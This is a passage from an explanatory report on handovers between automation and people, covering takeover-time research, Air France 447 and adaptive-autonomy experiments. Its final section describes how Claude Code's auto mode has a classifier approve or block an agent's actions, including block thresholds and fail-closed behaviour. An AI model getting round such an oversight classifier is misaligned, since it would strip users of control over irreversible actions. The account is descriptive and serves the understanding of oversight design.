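Handing control back to a person can go wrong partly because the person has lost skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched the automation for some years may have become a novice again, yet has to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

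The operator also lacks context. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must respond to an alarm at once acts on very little information.

The operator can't make up for this by watching closely either, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. Bainbridge therefore argues that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

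In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris linked the problem to situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Their experiment suggested that intermediate levels of automation preserve this awareness best.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in, and so about what it will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it in the 1990s among airline pilots, whose flight computers could change mode without a direct command. Even people who are paying attention can make this mistake. Suppose the insurer stops requiring approval for burst-hose claims and lets the system pay after an hour unless a handler objects. A handler who missed the announcement leaves a doubtful claim until after lunch, sure that the system won't pay it without his approval. Every change of mode creates another chance for confusion, so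 the risk is greater with adaptive autonomy than with a fixed arrangement.

### Better until it fails

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether people cope worse with a failure when the machine has been doing more. It ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, which combines level and stage, and correlated this ranking with the results. The correlation can range from +1, if each increase in automation improved the result, to −1, if each increase made it worse.

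| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.509 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

Human factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The analysis found no intermediate level of automation that avoided it, contrary to what Endsley and Kiris had suggested.

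The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that compared the two sides of this boundary, the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90. A plausible reason is that people who choose an action themselves have to keep up with the situation. For the insurer, the boundary lies between a system that estimates the cause of a leak and one that also proposes whether to pay. Recommendation mode already crosses this boundary, so a handler who approves every payment may still not be keeping up with the situation.

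The evidence for the boundary is thin, however. Six experiments crossed it, but only two appear to have measured manual performance after a failure. The meta-analysis was also based on rankings, so the insurer can't use it to estimate how many seconds or mistakes to expect. Most of the participants were students.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked 204 students to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other in an air traffic control simulation. For half of the students, the software highlighted all pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging routes, and the student decided which pairs needed action. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated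 version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix a missed conflict, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many they fixed.

Across both groups, students also caught fewer of these conflicts when they were busier or more tired than usual. When a student's workload rose by one point on a ten-point scale, the odds of catching one fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4, but fatigue had no significant effect when students with the more automated version were analysed separately. The workload result is a concern for the insurer because its system is most likely to reach its limits after a storm, when the handlers are busiest.

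But these links are not yet reliable enough to serve as triggers. In an earlier experiment by the same team, which used only the more automated version, workload had no effect and people reacted more slowly as their trust in the automation rose. In the new experiment, trust made no significant difference to students using that version, but those using the less automated one caught more of the conflicts the software missed as their trust rose. The software also failed on one conflict in five, which gave the students more reason to stay alert than a handler who sees one failure a month would have.

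### How long a takeover takes

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself and the driver may watch a film but must take over on request. Takeover time is usually the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is the time from the request to the point where the automation can no longer continue, such as a blocked lane or the end of the road markings.

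*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Comparisons within the studies show some reasons for this variation.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds longer |
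| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Audible request instead of a visual one | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes and audible requests each rest on five or fewer studies.

The time budget makes the other figures harder to interpret. Drivers who have more time use more of it, so takeover time partly reflects how long they choose to take. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that those drivers needed 20 seconds. A quick takeover also doesn't show that a driver has understood the road ahead, because timing stops when the driver first touches the controls. Almost all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five used real cars.

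*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers should get to take back control. Researchers often use seven seconds, but their recommendations range from about 5 to 15. No single number suits every road. In one experiment, seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Drivers given too little time overreact or crash, while those given too much may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

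Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should calculate a budget for each takeover:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to steady the car and complete a manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues subtracted observed takeover times from the budgets other researchers recommended and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the budget is therefore for what the driver does after taking the wheel.

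They also draw the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows, then peak and slowly get worse. The curve combines separate findings qualitatively. Nobody has yet measured its shape, but Liang and colleagues propose simulator experiments that could. The outcomes include comfort and efficiency as well as safety. There is better evidence that extra time eventually stops making takeovers safer than that it makes them more dangerous, apart from the risk that drivers ignore an early request.

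### Why the average is a poor guide

Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take far longer, so takeover times are right-skewed. A time budget based on the average can therefore be too short for many drivers.

Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that drivers have 7 seconds to begin responding. If the times followed a normal distribution, about 0.4 percent of drivers would not respond in time. If they followed a lognormal distribution, which is skewed toward longer times, with the same average and standard deviation, the share would be 2.1 percent, about five times as high.

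Conditions that slow people down also make their takeover times vary more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation. If holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the average in this example, and the standard deviation stays at half the average, the share of drivers who run out of time rises fivefold to 10.5 percent, although the average rises by less than half.

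If the prediction is only an average, adding a buffer can still leave slow drivers too little time. With 6 seconds added to the original 3, nearly every driver would respond within the 9-second budget, but about 9 percent would have less than four seconds left. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review found that drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below a set rate. The car should therefore predict how long a slow response would take in the present conditions. In this example, 95 percent of drivers respond within 5.8 seconds and 99 percent within 8.1, so leaving 99 percent of them at least four seconds would require a budget of about 12 seconds.

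### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Shortly after 2:00 Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots flew on through cloud over the Atlantic.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure air pressure, which the aircraft uses to calculate its speed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The automatic thrust control disconnected too, and the flight controls switched to a setting without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One co-pilot took over. The aircraft was in turbulence, rolling to the right, and close to its maximum altitude.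 Neither co-pilot had in-flight training in manual handling at that altitude.

He overcorrected the roll and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and within a minute left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

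The autopilot handed over control because it could not work without reliable speed readings, but the same fault left the pilots without them too. The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for up to 61. Any handover triggered by falling data quality carries this risk, because the person taking over may also have bad data.

The crew also had to work out the cause themselves, because no message reported that the aircraft's computers had detected inconsistent speeds. The BEA found that the crew received only a rapidly changing list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and flight protections. The pilots noticed within about ten seconds that the speeds were wrong but never connected this with the procedure for unreliable speed.

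Mode confusion probably made things worse. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, vanished and came back several times. Before the fault, the bars had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude, but they returned in a different mode, which at one point indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the change. The BEA thinks the pilot likely tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at cruising level.

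The stall warning also depended on the speed data. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that controlled the warning, and it stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up.

The handover was one of several causes of the crash. The BEA also points to the pilot's abrupt control movements, weak training and poor coordination in the cockpit. Other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising height and stayed close to their flight paths, but they had not carried out the emergency procedure for unreliable speed either. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had still taken this record and the existence of a procedure as a sign that the risk was under control. A record of handovers that ended well is therefore weak evidence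 that people know how to handle them.

The insurer could face a similar problem if its database of earlier claims developed a fault. The system could no longer tell old damage from new and would pass its claims to the handlers, who would look up old damage in the same database. In a good handover, the system would identify the faulty database and suggest a source that still works, such as an assessor's photographs. The pilots of Flight 447 had such a source, since the procedure for unreliable speed relies on the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust, which pilots can set without knowing the speed.

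### Too late, too early, too often, or without context

A handover comes too late when the person has less time than they need to take over. For example, the insurer's system might work on a storm claim until an hour before a reply is due and then hand it over unresolved. It should pass on such claims early enough for a slow handler to finish them on a busy day, so it has to predict its own failure at least that far in advance.

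If the system asks a person to take over too early, the person may see no reason to act. Suppose it hands an insurance claim to a handler because a plumber's report, due next week, might change the decision. The handler finds nothing to decide yet and puts the claim aside. By the time the report arrives, the system has stopped working on the claim and the handler has forgotten it. An early warning is useful only if the system keeps control until an agreed time.

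Handovers that come too often leave people too little time to decide. If a claims handler needs ten minutes to catch up on a half-finished claim and receives six an hour, he has no time left to decide any of them. People also stop trusting alarms that sound often. In the control setting that Flight 447 had entered, moderate turbulence can set off brief stall warnings that require no drastic action. The BEA found that almost all the crews who heard the warning in earlier incidents thought it surprising and irrelevant. Raising the threshold for a handover reduces the number of alarms but delays those that remain.

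A person can also be handed a situation without enough context to understand it. The captain of Flight 447 returned to alarms that kept starting and stopping, and to two colleagues who said they had lost control and had tried everything. The aircraft was falling fast but was still close to its altitude when he had left. To understand this, he needed to ask what had happened in the previous 90 seconds, but he had no time.

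Better displays can supply only part of the missing context. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025) reviewed 34 studies and identified 23 factors that affect what drivers know when they take over. Some concern the driver and what he was doing before the request, rather than the car or the road. An insurer can at least control what arrives with the claim. A useful note would give the reason for the handover, the data the system now treats as unreliable, any promises to the customer, any irreversible steps, and the deadline for acting. A full log of the system's actions would contain most of this, but the handler would have to search for it.

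### Falling back without an immediate takeover

Some systems can avoid an urgent handover by moving to a safe fallback state that needs no immediate human action. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

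An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, but Flight 447 had something like a temporary fallback. According to the BEA, the control setting it entered practically maintains level flight without the pilot moving the stick forward or back, so in turbulence the pilot mainly has to make small corrections to keep the wings level. This would have given the crew time to read the instruments and set the thrust, though it would not have been safe for long because the engines were producing too little thrust to hold the speed.

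The insurer has an easier task. When the system reaches its limits, it can stop new payments, leave the drying equipment running and tell the customer when to expect an answer. The handler can pick up the claim an hour later. But if the system also cancelled the equipment, mould might spread while the claim waited. A safe fallback has to specify which actions stop and which continue, and it must not depend on the data that have just failed.

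Waiting is also safe only for a while, because rental costs build up, the customer may have nowhere to cook, and a reply may become overdue. The fallback therefore has its own time limit, and someone has to be responsible for the claim before that limit is reached.

### From seconds to hours

The reasoning behind takeover times in cars also applies to claims handling, medicine and software development, but the times themselves do not. A driver can look up and see the road, but a claims handler has to read a file, and a programmer who takes over an AI agent's unfinished work may need hours to understand what it changed. Bainbridge's operators, who came in 15 to 30 minutes early, are probably a better comparison than drivers.

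In an office, takeover time should also include the wait before anyone opens the case. If the storm queue is six days long and a claim takes 40 minutes to understand, shortening the summary will have almost no effect on takeover time. The insurer should prioritize claims whose fallback is about to expire.

A single fault can send an organisation hundreds of cases at once, whereas a driver takes over only one car. If the insurer withdraws autonomy for all 500 burst-hose claims in a week, and each takes ten minutes to read, its handlers will need about 83 hours just to read them. The insurer may have to send handlers the riskiest claims first and put the rest on hold.

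Speed is also a worse measure of success in an office than in a car. A driver who brakes has at least reacted to something, but a handler who accepts a claim three seconds after receiving it has probably not read it, especially if approving prompts has become a habit. The insurer would learn more by recording how long handlers take to reach a decision that a later audit confirms. It should also plan for slow cases, since a few difficult files may take ten times as long as the typical one.

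In medicine and software, the risk of a handover depends on the task. A radiologist can usually take a few minutes over a scan that the AI could not classify, and the scan does not change in the meantime. An anaesthetist who takes over a drug infusion from an automated system is closer to the pilot's position, because the patient's condition keeps changing and stopping the drug may itself be dangerous. A software agent can often leave its unfinished changes in a separate copy of the program, where they do no harm. But if it stops halfway through converting a live customer database, the programmer may have to deal with an emergency.

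People probably lose skill in all of these fields, though the loss may take years to show. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. The insurer's handlers could get this practice at little extra cost from the random audits in which they judge claims without seeing the system's decisions.

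## What have experiments on adaptive autonomy found?

Handovers take attention and cause confusion, so adaptive autonomy is worthwhile only if the benefits of well-timed switching outweigh these drawbacks. To test this, an experiment should compare people working alone, automation at a fixed level, and automation that switches between levels. Without the fixed-level condition, it can show that automation helps but not that switching does. Most of the experiments below leave out at least one of these three conditions.

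### Switching by the clock

The simplest way to decide when to switch modes is to follow a fixed schedule. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, asked people to run a constantly changing control task while monitoring a second task. They automated the control task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, and participants did it by hand for the rest. Other trials were fully manual or fully automated. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, lists 30 participants.

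The level of automation affected performance on the control task more than how long the automation ran. Low-level automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave people better situation awareness, but this neither improved their performance nor reduced their workload. The automation schedule mainly affected perceived workload and performance on the monitoring task. Monitoring improved as the automation ran for longer. The level with the best performance did not achieve it on the schedule that was best overall, so the benefits of level and schedule did not add together.

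This suggests that the insurer should decide which parts of a claim to automate before deciding when to automate them. But the experiment switched modes on a timetable, whether or not the person needed help at that moment, so it is a weak test of adaptive autonomy. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) adds that regular cycling is problematic in the long term because of the burden each handover imposes.

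### Switching on the operator's state

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used brain signals to trigger automation. Twelve student air traffic controllers wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG) while they managed simulated traffic. Software learned to estimate each student's workload from EEG recorded during three minutes of light traffic and three of heavy traffic. Each student then managed two 15-minute scenarios in which traffic grew from light to heavy. In one, the radar display changed whenever the student's estimated workload, averaged over 30 seconds, rose above a personal threshold. It hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, showed only critical alarms, made collision warnings more noticeable and highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio.

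The help came on more often in heavy traffic, as intended. When it was available, the students reacted faster and their estimated workload in heavy traffic was lower. Their own ratings of workload were also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence is fragile. The team ran seven statistical tests, and the four significant results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.045. None would pass a standard correction for seven tests, which requires a value below about 0.007. The experiment also had no fixed version of the help, so a display that always hid irrelevant aircraft might have worked just as well. The system adapted only what the students saw, which belongs to the first two of the four stages of automation, and the students made every decision in both scenarios.

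The kind of help also matters. *What to Automate* (2013) tested operators of an unmanned ground vehicle on a visually demanding task. Operators who received spoken or other audible alerts performed better and worried less, although they felt more time pressure and effort. The experiment also tested a driving aid, which relieved operators of an action that was not the bottleneck.

Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, did change who was in control. They asked 31 people to steer a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and, six times per drive, to change a CD in a player beside them. An eye tracker recorded when they looked away from the road. Each person drove under three arrangements:

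- **Manual:** the driver always steered.
- **Backup:** the driver steered, but the car took over once the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. The driver regained control after watching the road for 4.5 seconds.
- **Forced:** the car steered, but the driver had to take over after looking away for 1.5 seconds.

The forced arrangement resembles a common strategy in cars on sale in 2017, which handed control back to drivers who failed to supervise the automated steering.

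| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, only while the driver steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who liked it best | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced arrangement had the lowest average error because the car steered for 76 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent under backup. But its typical worst moment was the most dangerous of the three, so an organisation that judged the arrangements by average error alone would choose the wrong one. At that moment the middle of the car was 3.14 metres from the centre of a 5-metre-wide lane, which put it over the line. This was significantly worse than under backup, but not significantly different from manual driving.

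The forced arrangement also failed to keep drivers' eyes on the road. They seemed to look away slightly more than when they steered throughout. The insurer could make the same mistake if it noticed its handlers approving payments without reading them and then made them decide every claim themselves, giving more work to people it had just found inattentive.

Cabrall and colleagues found that backup was better than manual driving on every measure in the table, using a strict threshold for significance. But the automated steering never failed, and they didn't test leaving it on throughout, which would have kept the car in the centre of the lane and done better than all three arrangements. The experiment therefore shows that the direction of a switch matters a great deal, but not that switching is better than leaving reliable automation on. Drivers also looked away more under backup than under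 the other two arrangements, which is harmless only while the automation works.

### Who should start the switch?

In *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation* (2012), Sauer, Kao and Wastell trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated industrial process and then tested them for four hours, partly under loud noise. The system changed the level of automation for one group when certain events occurred, and for a second group based on the operator's performance. The third group changed the level themselves.

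None of the three arrangements clearly outperformed the others. People who controlled the level themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those with the performance-based trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either other group. However, with about a dozen people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between two groups, roughly 1.2 standard deviations, so it does not show that the arrangements perform equally well.

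Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, compared switching by the driver with switching by the car in a driving simulator. The 24 drivers always steered, but the steering had a slow setting, which suits straight roads, and a fast one, which suits sharp bends. In one condition, the car changed the setting at fixed places along the route. In another, the driver changed it by pressing a button, and a dashboard arrow recommended a setting at the same places. Two more conditions each kept one setting throughout.

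Switching by the driver and switching by the car were both better than being stuck with the wrong setting. On the bends, drivers kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car made the change. One driver who had the choice took all the bends on the slow setting, and others spent effort working out when to press the button. Drivers who had the choice switched 5.5 times on average, compared with three times for the car. Effort did not differ significantly during overtaking, perhaps because the car changed the steering while drivers were still weaving through traffic.

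Drivers' opinions were much more divided than their performance. Twelve drivers ranked the automatic system first of the four, but ten ranked it third or last. Only four ranked the button that low. When choosing between the two, 11 preferred the car to switch and 13 preferred to switch themselves. An organisation that imposes automatic switching because it performs better on average may therefore face strong opposition from a large minority.

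The comparison favoured the car in one respect, because the researchers knew the road and chose the right places to switch in advance. A system that has to detect task changes itself will sometimes be wrong. The comparison also favoured the drivers, because they received the same information as the car, which made their condition closer to prompted choice than to free choice. *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress* (Sauer, Kao and colleagues, 2011), an earlier experiment with 60 people, had distinguished between these two kinds of choice.

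User-initiated switching can also stop being adaptive. Melman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which operators found the automatic triggers confusing or inappropriate and preferred to control the level of automation themselves. They often selected the highest level, which left them little to do and exposed them to the usual risks of fixed high automation.

### Why performance triggers can feel like a correction

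Suppose the insurer wants its system to take over repair pricing when a handler is struggling. The system could step in when more than 60 claims are waiting, or when the handler has made two pricing mistakes in a day. Both rules might give him the same help on the same afternoon, but under the second he also learns that he has done badly, just after he has done so. He may have been about to fix the mistake himself, and he now has to worry about the next one as well as the work.

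Performance-based triggers sometimes cause stress. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a review of the field, attributes this to operators' worry about losing control whenever they falter, and to the frustration they can feel when a system reacts instantly to a small error they feel able to recover from.

The 2012 result may also have a more mundane explanation. According to Melman and colleagues, the performance-based trigger may not have been sensitive enough, so the automation rarely adapted. People in that group may then have felt overworked because they got less help, rather than because the help felt like criticism. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and they call for opposite remedies. If the trigger was too insensitive, it should react to smaller drops in performance, but if the help felt like criticism, that change would make the problem worse.

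Johnson describes two compromises that reduce the risk of a system stepping in too readily. The system can require both a drop in performance and a sign of high workload before it switches, or it can ask the person whether to step in. A third problem would remain for the insurer, which often learns about a pricing mistake only weeks later, from an audit. A rule that depends on a handler's mistakes would therefore usually react too late to help.

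### An average of 35 studies

Johnson's meta-analysis combined experiments from 2000 to 2025. A search found 280 records, and 35 studies met the criteria. The table reports Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Positive values favour adaptive automation, so a positive value for workload means that people felt their workload was lower. The last column converts each value to a rank, assuming that scores are normally distributed.

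| Outcome | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval | Share of the comparison group that the average person with adaptive automation would outdo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but not stated | 66% |

These benefits are moderate, and the evidence is strongest for workload. Laboratory studies can rarely measure accidents, so the safety figure mostly reflects substitutes such as situation awareness and responses to simulated failures.

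The averages don't show how much of the benefit comes from switching, because some studies compared adaptive automation with manual work and others compared it with automation at a fixed level. If half the studies found an effect of 0.6 over manual work and the other half found 0.1 over fixed automation, the average would be 0.35. Most of that benefit would come from having automation at all, and an organisation that already uses a fixed system would gain only 0.1. Some individual studies do make the more useful comparison, with fixed automation. Johnson reports that in experiments by de Visser and Parasuraman (2011) on working with robots, people had a lower workload with adaptive help than with either fixed help or none, and by the end they trusted adaptive help more than fixed help.

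The averages also combine system-initiated and user-initiated switching. Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state had the strongest effects, followed by those based on events, and that performance-based triggers had the weakest and least consistent effects. That order fits the 2012 experiment, but Johnson gives no figures for the three groups, so readers can't judge how large the differences are.

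The paper also does not list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, although its stated method includes the usual statistics for this. Its three intervals all extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a coincidence if different numbers of studies measured each outcome, so they are probably rough approximations. Johnson says Kaber and Endsley's experiment showed that intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance, but Kaber and Endsley report that performance was best with low-level automation and that intermediate levels did not improve it. The direction of the averages is plausible, but the exact numbers should not be relied on much.

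None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills after months of adaptive automation. Two tested people on manual work after they had used the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. Adaptive autonomy might preserve skill by giving people regular practice, or erode it by removing the difficult moments from which they would have learned most, and these experiments don't show which is more likely.

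### Choosing roles with an AI partner

Most research on adaptive autonomy concerns vehicles and control rooms. Two recent experiments studied something closer to shared decisions with AI. Both tested real people, whereas the A²C framework for security teams was tested with simulated experts.

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied "hand-and-brain" chess, in which two partners choose each move together. The brain names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the hand decides which piece of that type to move and where. Each of 21 club players partnered with an AI of intermediate strength and chose which role to take on every turn, leaving the other to the AI. Over 1,167 moves, the players switched roles 405 times.

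Their reasons had to do with effort and trust. Many chose to be the hand when they had too many options and wanted the AI to narrow them down. They chose to be the brain when a mistake would be serious, because naming the piece limited the damage the AI could do. One player began restricting the AI in this way after it lost him a knight early on. Another let the AI name the piece when the right answer was obvious, to see whether it would choose correctly. Switching gave him an easy way to test the AI. A claims handler could similarly test a system by giving it an easy claim.

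Nargund and colleagues found that players did not switch noticeably more often in objectively critical positions. Their "fragility" score, which is higher when the game is close to a turning point, was not significantly different before a switch. Yet players often gave difficulty as their reason for switching. A position that is hard for a beginner may be routine for an expert, so a trigger based only on the task's complexity would miss many of the times a person wants to change roles.

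Moves after a switch were worse, losing an average of 79 hundredths of a pawn, compared with 60 when the player kept the same role. Switching may have distracted players, who had to think about both the position and the division of work. They may also have switched when they were already in trouble that the fragility score did not capture. Nobody played with a fixed role, so the experiment cannot show whether freedom to switch helped or harmed players overall.

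The researchers also trained a classifier to predict switches from the board, the player's eye movements, the time used and earlier choices. It scored 0.56 on PR-AUC, a measure of how well it ranked switches above non-switches, where random guessing would score 0.39. About half of its predicted switches were wrong, and it missed 44 percent of the real ones. A version using only the board position scored 0.51, and one using only eye movements and timing scored 0.42, so the eye tracking added little. Predictions this weak might justify a discreet suggestion to the player, as Nargund and colleagues recommend, but not an automatic change of roles.

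### Learning which help to give

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues let software choose the form of help for each decision. Participants had to pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, based on facts such as his goals and medical conditions. The software could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation on request. Participants always made the decision themselves, so the software only switched within recommendation mode or between that mode and no AI help.

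The team developed the switching rule in three steps:

1. They gave 142 people randomly chosen forms of help and recorded how well they did.
2. They described each decision by five facts: the type of question, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done on such questions, how much they had known at the start, and how much they enjoy thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. These facts can combine in 64 ways.
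3. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the best results, to find the best form of help for each combination. One version aimed for correct decisions and another for learning, which they measured with later questions that people answered without help.

They then tested these rules in two experiments with 316 and 964 people. In both, the version that aimed for correct decisions led to significantly higher accuracy than every alternative, including a fixed policy of always showing a recommendation with an explanation. According to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), people with adaptive help in many cases did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Most of the older experiments had far fewer participants and did not compare switching with good fixed alternatives.

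Learning was harder to improve. The version designed to improve learning taught people more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among those with a low need for cognition. The researchers suspect that the software had too few useful options, because hardly any known form of AI help reliably teaches people anything.

The accuracy result has a large limitation, because the software had information on whether each AI recommendation was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep other influences out of the results. It could have a considerable effect on accuracy. In the two experiments, the AI was wrong on 28.6 percent of questions. Suppose that people accept every recommendation they see and are right 60 percent of the time without one. If they always see the recommendation, they will be right 71.4 percent of the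 time. If the software hides only the wrong recommendations, and all of them, this rises to 88.6 percent. If it hides half of all recommendations at random, accuracy falls to 65.7 percent, which is worse than always showing them. The benefit of adaptive help therefore depends heavily on how well the system can identify its own mistakes.

In the first stage, when help was available on request, people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for it, while those with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to ask. User-initiated switching therefore adapts help to people's willingness to ask, which may differ from their need for it. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues) also proposes learning which form of support to give a particular person for a particular case.

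### The missing experiments on data maturity

Almost all these triggers concern the person or an event in the task. Cabrall and colleagues list five established kinds of trigger, which are critical events, the operator's performance, models, physiological signals such as eye movements, and combinations of these. Johnson sorts the 35 studies by whether the trigger was the operator's state, an event, performance or a mixture. Neither list has a category for the quality of the data the automation uses.

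Aricò and colleagues describe an experiment by Abbass and others that combined EEG signals with indicators of air traffic complexity. Four operators did better when the adaptive system was on, but that is too few to show how much the complexity indicators contributed.

None of the experiments described here varied data maturity. The closest is *The Effects Of The Adaptability And Reliability Of Automation On Performance* (2009), which examined how reliable the automation was and how appropriately it responded to changes in demand. Reliability differs from data maturity because a system can be right very often before anyone has the results to show it. In the Harvard experiments, the software had perfect information about the AI's errors throughout, so data maturity did not vary there either.

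A trigger based on workload can conflict with one based on data maturity, as it would for the insurer after a storm. An experiment that measured only the handlers' stress and speed would probably make the workload trigger look better, even if the system was paying the wrong claims.

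## How do AI systems in use today switch modes?

Two deployments show how switching works in practice. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can take many actions alone and asks its user about others. Within five months of 2026, its default changed from asking about most actions to asking about few. In breast-cancer screening, an AI system's risk score can determine how many radiologists read a scan. A radiologist still read every scan in the main screening studies, which covered hundreds of thousands of women.

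### How Claude Code routes an action

Claude Code works on a program through many small actions, such as reading a file, changing a line or running a command. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This is recommendation mode, applied to one action at a time. In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier makes most of the approval decisions, so that the model doing the work does not approve its own actions.

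Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describe the route that an action takes, with some exceptions:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule so broad that it would let almost any program run.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder. Users can inspect and undo these edits later with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.
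3. Other actions go to the classifier. A quick first check, which leans towards blocking, clears most of them. A slower check, which reasons in writing, then re-examines whatever the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude learns the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again.

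How an action is handled depends mainly on how far its effects reach and whether they can be undone, rather than on how difficult it is. Even a complex rewrite of half a program needs no check if it stays inside the project folder. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, releases to live systems and changes to shared infrastructure, even though each may take only one short command.

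Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the prompted action, so the fallback to manual approval has almost no hysteresis. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A quick return is reasonable in that case, but less so if the agent has misunderstood the task, since a single approval is weak evidence that it now understands. Users cannot change the two thresholds. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run, so the fallback does not depend on a working classifier.

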